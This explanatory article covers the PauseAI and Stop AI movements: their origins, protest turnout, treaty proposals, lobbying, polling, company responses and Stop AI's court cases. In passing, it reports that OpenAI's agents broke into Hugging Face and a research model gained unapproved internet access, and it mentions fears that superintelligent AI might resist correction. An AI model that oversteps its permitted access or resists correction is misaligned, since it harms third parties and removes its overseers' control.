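# PauseAI, Stop AI and grassroots activism for pausing frontier AI development

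## What are PauseAI and Stop AI, and how large have their protests become?

PauseAI and Stop AI are activist groups that want companies to stop building more powerful artificial intelligence. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023, and it is an international federation of mostly volunteer chapters. Stop AI formed in California in 2024. Both groups are concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and believe that future versions of these systems could cause human extinction.

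The worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Leading companies are trying to build it, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it would pursue the aims its makers intended or let them correct it. People might be unable to stop a system that did neither. Some researchers in the industry share this fear. One at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Such estimates are personal judgements, and other researchers have given much lower and much higher figures.

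PauseAI uses "pause" to mean a halt to training more powerful general-purpose AI until developers can show that it is safe and the public has democratic control over it. Stop AI wants a permanent ban. A moratorium is any suspension of an activity, voluntary or legally binding, usually until stated conditions are met, so a pause is one kind of moratorium.

### From an open letter to a federation

The demand for a pause is slightly older than PauseAI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading lab paused.

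Meindertsma had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thought that AI's abilities were growing faster than research on controlling it, and that extinction might be close. Two months after the letter, he put his job as head of a software firm on hold and started PauseAI in Utrecht. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

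For two and a half years PauseAI was a loose network of volunteers who talked on Discord, a chat platform. Individual members, most with no organising experience, started groups in their own countries. A leadership team of about twenty set the direction, with different people attending each meeting. In December 2025 a small paid staff took over. The chief executive, Maxime Fournes, had worked in deep learning for about ten years and then spent two unpaid years building PauseAI France. Meindertsma chairs the board.

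The federation has more than fifteen national groups. Each adopts a common charter, mission and code of conduct but runs its own campaigns. The global body licenses the PauseAI name to the chapters and can withdraw the licence. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, although PauseAI lists the American group's director, Holly Elmore, beside the heads of the national chapters. The British chapter explains in *One year of PauseAI UK* that the American group is fully independent and collaborates with the others only informally.

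PauseAI says it has done all this on less than $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026. In mid-2026 its leaders warned that their funds would run out in October and said they needed at least $300,000 a year to keep going. PauseAI UK, which costs about £100,000 a year, had an earlier deadline because the global body could fund it only until the end of June. Shortly before then, the chapter's own appeal had raised about £5,000.

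It is unclear how the global body kept operating after October. The movement continued, with a PauseAI march in London in November and a demonstration by its Swedish chapter in December. But chapters are meant to raise their own money, so their protests are weak evidence that the central staff are still paid. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) wrote on 25 November that grassroots groups had been very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field and needed money within weeks. Gates founded such a group and is not neutral, but PauseAI's known finances do not contradict the assessment.

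### Stop AI

Stop AI is based in Oakland, California. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were among its founders. The group came out of the same Bay Area protest scene as PauseAI US and later broke with it. Stop AI wants a ban on developing artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual work.

Stop AI is best known for direct action, meaning protest that obstructs its target instead of appealing to officials. Members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. A few people can block a door, so turnout is a poor measure of the group. Turnout matters much more to PauseAI, which uses protests to show politicians how many people care.

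### The protests

PauseAI's first protests were tiny. Politico counted five people at one in Brussels, and a London protest the same year drew two. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) quotes Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, as saying that he and the campaigner who organised the chapter's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's offices, were the only people there.

The group then held small protests in many cities. In *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, the organisers announced gatherings at seven locations in six countries for 21 October 2023. The next protest was at Bletchley Park, where the British government was hosting the first international summit on AI safety. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) advertised it for 1 November. PauseAI lists the countries that took part in this and the later summit protests but gives no attendance figures.

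In June 2025, PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside Google DeepMind in London. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at a few dozen. The protest took place during a PauseAI training conference that had brought about 60 volunteers to the city from around the world, so much of the crowd was probably PauseAI's own organisers.

Estimates conflict for the march of 28 February 2026, which went past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google around King's Cross. PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300 people in its press release. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, and also reported a figure of 500 from the co-organiser, Pull The Plug, for everyone who came during the day, including to a discussion after the march. Those numbers are compatible, but a volunteer wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) that "thousands"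 marched, which is almost certainly wrong, since the organisers themselves claimed far fewer.

Many of the marchers had come for reasons other than a pause. Pull The Plug, a new British group, campaigns on the present harms of AI and wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how it develops. People in the crowd told Transformer about the water data centres use and about AI companies copying artists' work. PauseAI UK estimates that the two groups brought equal numbers of people, which would make its own share about 150.

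PauseAI's rally of 21 November 2026 was larger, though by an uncertain amount. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that around 1,000 people demanded a moratorium, but doesn't name the place or who counted. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, published on 22 November by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, very probably covers the same event. It reports that "hundreds" walked from the BBC to Downing Street on a march that PauseAI organised, which is consistent with a crowd of 1,000 or half that size.

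By then other groups were protesting too, with varying aims. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside a software industry conference on 17 September. The Freeze AI walkout of 20 October came closer to PauseAI's position. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) describes a nationwide American protest for a freeze on rapid AI development and for regulation by Congress. Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug organised the London march of 5 December, which had wider aims. The invitation, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists surveillance, misinformation, copyright and environmental damage, and asks for regulation and democratic oversight but not a pause. PauseAI's Swedish chapter drew several hundred people in Stockholm to call for a pause, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm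 för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026).

| Date | Place and target | Led by | Demand | Turnout (who counted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Brussels, Microsoft's lobbying office | PauseAI | Pause | 5 (Politico) |
| 21 October 2023 | Seven locations in six countries, before the UK summit | PauseAI and allies | No superintelligence; companies to back a pause | – |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, AI Safety Summit | PauseAI | Pause | – |
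| February 2024 | San Francisco, OpenAI | PauseAI | Pause; no military use | – |
| May 2024 | Thirteen countries, before the Seoul summit | PauseAI | Pause | – |
| February 2025 | Several countries, for the Paris summit | PauseAI | Pause | – |
| June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | PauseAI | DeepMind to keep its safety commitments | A few dozen (Transformer) |
| 28 February 2026 | London, King's Cross: OpenAI, Meta, Google | PauseAI UK, Pull The Plug and others | Pause, with wider aims | Over 300 (PauseAI); 300 at peak (Transformer); 500 over the day (Pull The Plug); "thousands" (Extinction Rebellion UK) |
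| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, Dreamforce conference | Stop the AI Race | An end to the AI race | About two dozen (Torrez) |
| 20 October 2026 | United States, including OpenAI's headquarters | Freeze AI | Freeze; regulation by Congress | – |
| 21 November 2026 | Probably London, BBC to Downing Street | PauseAI | Moratorium | About 1,000 (Mills); hundreds (Anadolu Ajansı) |
| 5 December 2026 | London, BBC to Downing Street | Extinction Rebellion, Pull The Plug | Regulation and democratic oversight | Hundreds (Mills) |
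| 5 December 2026 | Stockholm, Medborgarplatsen | PauseAI Sweden | Pause | Several hundred (Techkoll) |

### Does turnout double every seven months?

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, written before the November rally, the chapter claimed that attendance at its protests had doubled about every seven months since it began. The chapter called this growth "(very) roughly exponential" and offered it as evidence that a very large movement is possible.

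Judging by the November figure, PauseAI is growing faster than it claimed. An increase from 300 people on 28 February to 1,000 on 21 November is 1.7 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000/300) in 8.7 months, or one every five months.

But the answer depends heavily on which counts are used for the two events, and all of the following are defensible. If February's figure is Pull The Plug's 500, turnout doubled in almost nine months. If it is the 150 or so people PauseAI itself brought, arguably the fairer comparison with a march that PauseAI led alone, the doubling time falls to just over three months. If the "hundreds" in November were really 500, turnout grew from 300 at a rate of one doubling a year.

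The source of the seven-month doubling time is also unclear. Growth from a few dozen people in June 2025 to 300 the following February implies doubling about every three months, and growth from two people in 2023 to 300 implies doubling about every four. The chapter may have fitted a curve through smaller protests as well.

The growth rate determines when PauseAI UK's protests could reach the size it hopes for. In one of its scenarios, protests keep doubling until a serious but survivable AI disaster alarms the public, a million people march in Westminster, and the prime minister commits to opening negotiations for a global pause. Growing from 1,000 people to a million takes ten doublings. At seven months each, that would take nearly six years and put the march in autumn 2032; at five months each, it would happen in early 2031. A reader who commented on *One year of PauseAI UK* made the same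 calculation for the chapter's other scenario, in which it has 10,000 dedicated volunteers, and also got about six years. The reader compared protest growth with a forecast that AI will outperform top human experts by February 2029. At seven months per doubling, a London march would draw between 10,000 and 15,000 people by then.

These projections deserve little confidence in either direction, because both an exponential curve and a straight line can fit any two rising points. The straight line through 300 and 1,000 adds about 80 people a month and reaches a million in roughly a thousand years. Only a longer series of comparable counts could show which fits better, and PauseAI's protests have differed in their partners, their targets and who counted the crowd.

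The choice of protests also makes the growth look stronger than it was, because the figures come from events that PauseAI promoted as its largest yet, and each record is necessarily larger than the last. Two months before the November rally, the Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco drew about as many people as PauseAI had drawn in London the year before.

PauseAI UK expects exponential growth because it thinks the amount of evidence people need before they become worried follows a bell curve, and that AI's progress will carry more and more people past their thresholds. On that model, though, growth is steep only at first and slows once most of the people who can be persuaded have been. Protests also grow only if the people who become worried decide to march.

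PauseAI UK's growth in September 2026 looks more like a sudden jump than a smooth curve. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up within days, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned publicly of extinction and after news of AI agents hacking companies. Miller described three years of steady growth followed by a week when everything changed. The November protest came two months later, so a doubling time measured from February to November probably reflects that one shock more than any underlying rate. The turnout also suggests that few supporters march, since even if all 1,000 protesters had signed up in September, they would be at most a tenth of the new members.

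## What do the groups demand, and how do they expect to get it?

PauseAI wants governments to impose its pause through an international treaty. Under the October 2024 version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2024), national leaders would negotiate the treaty at a summit and every member of the United Nations would sign it. The treaty would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons.

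A developer would need the agency's approval twice, once before training a model above a certain size and again before releasing it. Independent testers would look for dangerous capabilities before any release. PauseAI's example of a size limit is one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. That limit is very low, since OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019 and people now run larger models on their phones. An agency that applied it would have to license thousands of harmless projects.

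A stricter rule would cover the most powerful models, which developers could train only if they could guarantee safety. It applies to any general-purpose model that meets at least one of three conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations;
- its capabilities are likely to exceed those of GPT-4.

PauseAI included the condition on capabilities because better algorithms can make smaller models dangerous too. The group acknowledges in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that this condition is tricky to enforce, because it is hard to predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

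Enforcement would rely mainly on tracking chips. Training at this scale takes thousands of specialised processors, and very few companies can make them. Inspectors could track the chips from the factory to the data centre, monitor energy use and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks tracking sales would expose at least some secret projects. It proposes punishing violators with economic sanctions and, in extreme cases, perhaps military force.

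These checks work less well as training gets cheaper. PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model will eventually cost only a few thousand dollars, so it also suggests limiting the publication of training algorithms and the improvement of chips. With those limits, a treaty aimed at a handful of companies would also restrict much of computer science and the semiconductor industry.

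### How the proposal has changed

In February 2025, PauseAI (2025) stopped defining its limit by comparison with GPT-4 and set it at a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored about the same, so the limit hardly moved. PauseAI made a bigger change to its plan for getting a treaty. It now considered ordinary negotiations too slow and too easy to veto, and asked for a new process that no single country could block. It also called the involvement of the United States and China crucial. Those requirements conflict, because either country can defeat the treaty by refusing to sign.

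The April 2026 version of the proposal included a different kind of veto (PauseAI, 2026). A large enough coalition of countries could block the deployment of even a safe superhuman system if they objected to its instructions or to the values its developers had given it. PauseAI UK explains in *One year of PauseAI UK* that countries afraid of missing out on AI's benefits could use the veto to demand a fair share, and that democracies could use it against a government planning to oppress its own people.

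The veto would probably make a pause longer, since solving the technical problem would no longer be enough to end it. PauseAI UK also expects the agency to control any superhuman system before deployment and to use that system to enforce the agreement. This would give one institution extraordinary power, and PauseAI has warned that centralising AI development in one organisation would create a single point of failure.

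The thresholds are out of date. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25, and there are certainly many more now. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10^25, but only to decide which developers have extra safety duties. Some capable models fall below that figure. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 88.5% on MMLU, so only the condition on capabilities would cover it.

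A pause at these limits would therefore cap new models well below the ones people already use. Companies could probably keep running their existing systems, as the pause supporter points out in Astral Codex Ten's imaginary dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. But they couldn't train successors, or even cheaper replacements of equal ability, without first guaranteeing that these were safe.

### Pause or permanent ban?

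Stop AI's demand is simpler. In its early statements, the group asked governments to shut down all work on general-purpose models, make companies destroy existing ones and permanently ban their development. It argues that no experiment could prove that a superintelligent system will never develop a goal that leads to human extinction.

PauseAI accepts that the problem may have no solution, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. How far its demand differs from a ban depends on what would end the pause, and PauseAI's standard for that varies. The proposal requires a guarantee of safety, and elsewhere PauseAI writes of "provably safe" AI. PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* requires only a clear consensus that developers can build and govern the systems safely. Scientists might reach such a consensus, but nobody knows how to prove that a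 large AI model is safe, so a pause under the stricter standard could easily become permanent.

PauseAI UK generally leaves the wording of a treaty to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. MIRI's draft (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. A related draft, *Article IV* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require countries to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit.

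The drafts also differ from PauseAI's proposal on who decides. MIRI's *Summary* describes an executive council that would govern by unanimous consent, with the United States and China as its first members. Each would therefore have a veto, which PauseAI wanted to deny to any single country. MIRI's arrangement seems more realistic about the two countries whose cooperation matters most, but it gives the rest of the world less reason to join.

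Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a milder treaty, under which a pause would begin only when government AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable. PauseAI would instead require developers to show safety before development continues.

### From voters to a treaty

In mid-2026, PauseAI's leaders published a detailed theory of change, which is an account of how a group's actions are supposed to lead to its goal. They believe that good briefings already persuade some legislators that AI could be catastrophic, but that those legislators do nothing because no voters are pressing them and they would be fighting a growing industry for no political reward. The leaders' main example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference but said she needed more public support.

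The explanation is plausible, but one conversation is weak evidence for it. Politicians can also ask for more public support as a polite way of declining. PauseAI acknowledges that countries agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. It argues that an AI pause needs such a constituency because the incentives to continue development are much greater.

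PauseAI thinks an international pause requires five things, and says it can help supply three of them: a public mandate that makes signing a treaty politically rewarding, enough political will in several major powers to make refusing to cooperate unattractive, and the ability to turn a sudden event into political action. It leaves the other two mostly to experts and policy organisations: an elite consensus that pausing is the responsible course, and a ready-to-use technical and legal framework.

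PauseAI looks least able to deliver political will in the major powers. In mid-2026 it had no organised presence in Asia, and it does not control PauseAI US, which lobbies Congress. Elites have moved more. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They asked for the ability to slow down later, which is much less than a pause now.

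The leaders describe their place in the wider movement using four roles defined by the activist and strategist Bill Moyer. "Citizens" make concern about the problem normal, "reformers" work inside institutions, "rebels" force the issue onto the agenda through defiance, and "change agents" organise the public. PauseAI considers itself a change agent, and counts MIRI and the campaign group ControlAI as reformers. Although PauseAI holds protests, it does not want to look like a rebel. Stop AI fits the rebel role much better because it uses blockades.

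The plan also depends on a triggering event, probably a serious accident or an alarming advance in AI. PauseAI expects a brief surge of public participation that only an existing movement could use. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, likewise suggests that durable AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. But no one can control how severe the crisis is, and an accident could also lead governments to compete harder to control the technology. The alarm of September 2026 partly tested the plan. A large number of people signed up to PauseAI UK, but no government opened negotiations for a pause.

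PauseAI's second route to a pause begins with the chip supply chain rather than a treaty. Its *Theory of Change* observes that Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for training, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the necessary machines. PauseAI would lobby these companies, and the governments with leverage over them, because it believes that if any one of them paused, the whole AI industry would. That claim is too strong, because Google designs its own AI chips and data centres would keep using the chips they already had.

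### Do voters want a pause, and would they act on it?

The theory assumes that public opinion can move governments on a question like this, but critics doubt that it has much influence. PauseAI replies that opinion matters once it is visible and organised, and that politicians give more weight to the number of letters from voters and the effort behind them than to the quality of the arguments. Polls measure only whether people agree, which is the first step.

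In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. In a Data for Progress poll of over 1,300 likely voters, reported by the progressive news site Common Dreams, 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The results came out one day after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, so the interviews probably preceded most of the alarm it caused. Because the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, the poll doesn't show how many people support each.

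PauseAI has written that the American public "strongly supports" a pause, citing polls that put support at 64% to 69%. Those percentages show how many people agree, but not how strongly they feel. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, in which most preferred measures for deploying AI safely over either an outright ban or a hands-off approach. This is compatible with the polls showing support for a pause, since people can accept a pause when a pollster describes one and still like regulation better.

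A demand to regulate AI is also easy to mistake for a demand to stop developing it. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked American adults in March whether the government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", and 74% said it was not, up from 69% a year earlier. People who want better privacy rules would give this answer, as would people who fear extinction.

None of these questions covered what people would give up for a pause. An older poll listed by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, comes closer, with 76% of voters saying they would prefer a local candidate who supports regulating AI. But it doesn't show whether AI would matter more to voters than prices or healthcare when they cast their ballots.

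Far fewer people are active supporters. PauseAI UK has about 20 volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who turn up fairly reliably when asked. It hopes for 10,000, enough to put about 15 in each parliamentary constituency, and estimates that at its present funding it has roughly a 20% chance of reaching that number before AI transforms society.

PauseAI has a reasonable explanation for this gap. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Almost all of them believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of activism. PauseAI therefore focuses on training organisers who recruit people they know. No one has shown that this can work fast enough.

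Opposition to data centres shows that campaigning on AI can win votes when AI affects people directly. William Lawrence, who wants a pause on both AI development and data centre construction, won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan in August 2026, partly by appealing to local fears about data centres. This supports PauseAI's view that politicians respond to organised voters, but the people who voted for Lawrence were not necessarily worried about superintelligence.

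Public opinion outside the United States is another obstacle to a global treaty. Majorities in most countries think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). An Edelman poll in November 2025 found that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans.

### What lobbying has achieved

PauseAI's volunteers have been better at getting meetings than their numbers would suggest. In December 2025 PauseAI UK proposed and helped to organise a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the House of Commons' second debating chamber. Debates there cannot change the law. The group wrote a memo for all MPs and drafted some of the speeches. The government still opposed a pause in 2026, when the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said a pause would leave AI "to be exploited by other nations".

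Eight members of the European Parliament attended PauseAI's conference there in February 2026. The most useful result may have been a suggestion from Brando Benifei, who played a leading part in writing the EU's AI Act. PauseAI's leaders say he proposed extending the Act's code of practice towards conditional restrictions on developing AI beyond certain capabilities. PauseAI UK gives a more modest account, in which he argued that the code could cover the models companies use internally. Only the first version would resemble a pause. Either way, it was a suggestion, and the code does not impose a pause.

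PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and 153 professors signed its appeal for limits on dangerous AI. In November 2026, the chapter asked Germany to start treaty negotiations with other EU states and partners such as Britain (PauseAI Deutschland, *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel*, 2026). This would let willing countries begin without waiting for the United States or China, but a treaty without those two would leave out most frontier developers.

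In April 2026, PauseAI US arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least sixty participants, who asked the offices to support a global treaty halting frontier AI and to speak publicly about extinction. As a compromise, they could ask offices to support the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bipartisan bill, then stuck in a Senate committee, that would have the government test advanced systems. Most conversations were with staff. A MIRI employee who took part came away encouraged but found it hard to tell how well the meetings had gone.

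None of this lobbying has produced a law that pauses AI. The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to the groups' demands, but it would end the pause once a regulator had set rules, whether or not anyone had worked out how to control AI. There is no good evidence that either group caused the bill. PauseAI UK's nearer-term requests are much smaller, including a liability law and a way to report novel AI cyberattacks to the government's AI Security Institute. Volunteers have a better chance of winning these measures, but the measures would not stop any training runs.

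### Could a pause backfire?

Kendall's objection, that China or another rival will take the lead if one country stops, is the most common one. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, answered that no serious advocate wants Britain to shut down its AI industry alone. Astral Codex Ten's dialogue mocks the same misunderstanding. In it, an opponent keeps attacking a one-sided pause while the supporter describes a mutual one.

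The critics' confusion is partly understandable. In both the 2024 and 2025 versions of its proposal, PauseAI said that individual countries "can and should" pause immediately, and singled out the United States and California. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has argued that everyone has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever others do, although she would prefer everyone to pause together. The Sanders–Casar bill would bind only American developers.

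A mutual pause answers the objection only if countries would agree to one. Chatham House considers an enforceable agreement politically untenable for now, because the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry and China can't accept outside access to confidential models and training processes. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* is similarly doubtful about even a narrow, verified slowdown. PauseAI points out that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about existential risk, and that an official Chinese safety framework now lists loss of control among the dangers. Verifying a pause by counting chips would also reveal less confidential information than inspecting models. These are good reasons to try negotiating, but they don't show that either government is willing to agree.

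In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose considers a global pause highly unlikely and worries that a temporary, partial pause would not lead to a global one. PauseAI agrees that a national or badly enforced pause could be worse than none, and aims to avoid this by communicating clearly and consistently what it wants. This seems inadequate, because legislators who respond to public pressure can still choose the version that is easiest to pass.

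Belrose also warned about hardware overhang, the computing power that would build up while training was on hold. If chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Developers could use all the accumulated computing power at once when the pause ended, and AI might advance too suddenly for anyone to adapt. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a critical reply to the writer Anton Leicht, lists today's small overhang among Leicht's reasons for not pausing.

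PauseAI would also pause relevant hardware improvements and would not let training resume until it was safe. An agency that approved training runs one at a time could raise the limit gradually. If the treaty holds, these measures mostly answer the objection that a pause would create an overhang of computing power. If the treaty collapsed after ten years, there would still be an overhang, and freezing chip research to prevent it would give the semiconductor industry a reason to oppose the treaty from the start.

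### Keeping a mass movement on course

A movement big enough to frighten politicians will contain people who want different things, and it could turn into a general campaign against AI. PauseAI's leaders take this risk seriously. Besides using the common charter and the revocable licence, they control the message by requiring chapters to route major press requests to the central organisation. PauseAI UK adds that the demand is harder to water down because it is in the group's name.

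These rules control the chapters better than the people who attend protests. PauseAI deliberately recruits through more immediate concerns, as in its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job", and hopes that people worried about unemployment will start to worry about extinction. It reports that people who joined the February march because of present harms came to support a pause during the discussion afterwards, but it has not published how many did.

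PauseAI's rules also don't bind PauseAI US. PauseAI tells its chapters to distance themselves from general hostility to AI, but at the American group's April conference, an organiser described collecting signatures from passers-by who asked whether the petition was for or against AI. Many signed as soon as they heard "anti-AI".

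## How have AI companies, courts and other safety groups responded?

AI companies have mostly ignored the protests, or called the police when protesters blocked their doors. PauseAI UK got more of a response in August 2025, when it recruited politicians to accuse Google DeepMind of breaking a promise.

Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. They agreed to test models before deploying them, to be open about the testing, and to disclose what part governments and other outsiders played in it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to TIME, it published a brief section on safety 22 days later and details of specific evaluations on 28 April. Google still did not say whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had taken part.

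PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs, of a "troubling breach of trust". PauseAI volunteers emailed their MPs asking them to sign the letter, and 63 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies did. It asked the company to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to say who tested each model and when.

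Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had earlier explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental", which is a poor excuse for a model it had already offered to hundreds of millions of users. The letter's case is weaker on testing, because Google said it had run safety tests before the release and the commitments required outside evaluators only "as appropriate".

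Google also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release. The company had not answered an earlier press question about this, so the letter and its coverage probably prompted at least this disclosure.

*One year of PauseAI UK* hints at a bigger success, noting that a couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before release. The timing fits, but nobody at Google or the institute has publicly credited the letter, which asked for openness about testing, not earlier access. Another plausible explanation is the closer partnership that Google DeepMind and the institute were probably already negotiating at the time, and which they announced in December 2025, within weeks of the model's release.

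It would help to know whether companies that received no such letter also gave the institute early access. A parliamentary question in January 2026 asked this about OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, but the minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What companies say about pausing

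Company leaders have become more open to slowing down together. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a U.S. watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Senior executives also signed an appeal that AI company employees sent to Washington that month, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

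Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said safety work did not have to wait for an exemption. The Associated Press reported both positions in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The suit gives companies a reason to want governments to organise any pause.

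OpenAI has twice paused some of its training after its own security failures. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. There is no evidence that protests caused either pause, and both ended without the international agreement or proof of safety that PauseAI wants.

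### Stop AI in court

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI before they started Stop AI. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).

In October 2024, Stop AI announced that its members would sit in front of OpenAI's gates, accept arrest, and return after each release until a court kept them in custody. They would then plead necessity, the defence that a crime was needed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. A jury's acquittal does not bind later courts, so winning would not have left them free to block AI offices whenever they liked, as one organiser hoped.

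Defendants who claim necessity in California must show that they acted in an emergency, that they had no adequate legal alternative, and that a reasonable person would also have thought the act necessary. The second condition is hard for protesters to meet when they can lobby, vote and demonstrate lawfully. Climate activists have had mixed results with the same defence.

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of them. It was a Saturday, and KQED reported that the offices were closed, so it is hard to argue that the blockade prevented any imminent harm. Police offered to let the protesters continue on the public pavement a few feet away. When the protesters refused, officers detained several of them and cut the chain.

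One defendant was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a San Francisco college for more than 40 years. She believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. A member of her defence team tried to make Altman testify by serving him a subpoena on stage at a public event in November 2025. A judge quashed it the next month, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

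At Kaufmyn's trial in 2026, the defence called Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as an expert witness. The jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours, which the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* lists as interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. According to her lawyer in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, the judge later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business on free speech grounds. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

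It is unclear whether the jury was allowed to consider necessity. Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue it but needed the judge's permission, and neither the prosecutors nor Gazetteer SF reported whether the judge gave it. Russell's testimony suggests jurors heard about the dangers of AI, evidence that would matter mainly to a necessity defence. But a judge can admit such evidence and still tell the jury that it cannot acquit on that ground. If that happened, the verdict does not show whether jurors found the extinction argument convincing. Stop AI had said this would be the first jury ever asked about the extinction threat.

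Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her co-defendants were Reichstadter and Kirchner. Police jailed Reichstadter in December 2025 for allegedly returning to OpenAI despite a court order, but he was free by the time Kaufmyn's trial began and spoke at her press conference. There is no public record of a verdict in his case. Kirchner missed a hearing on 21 November 2025, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

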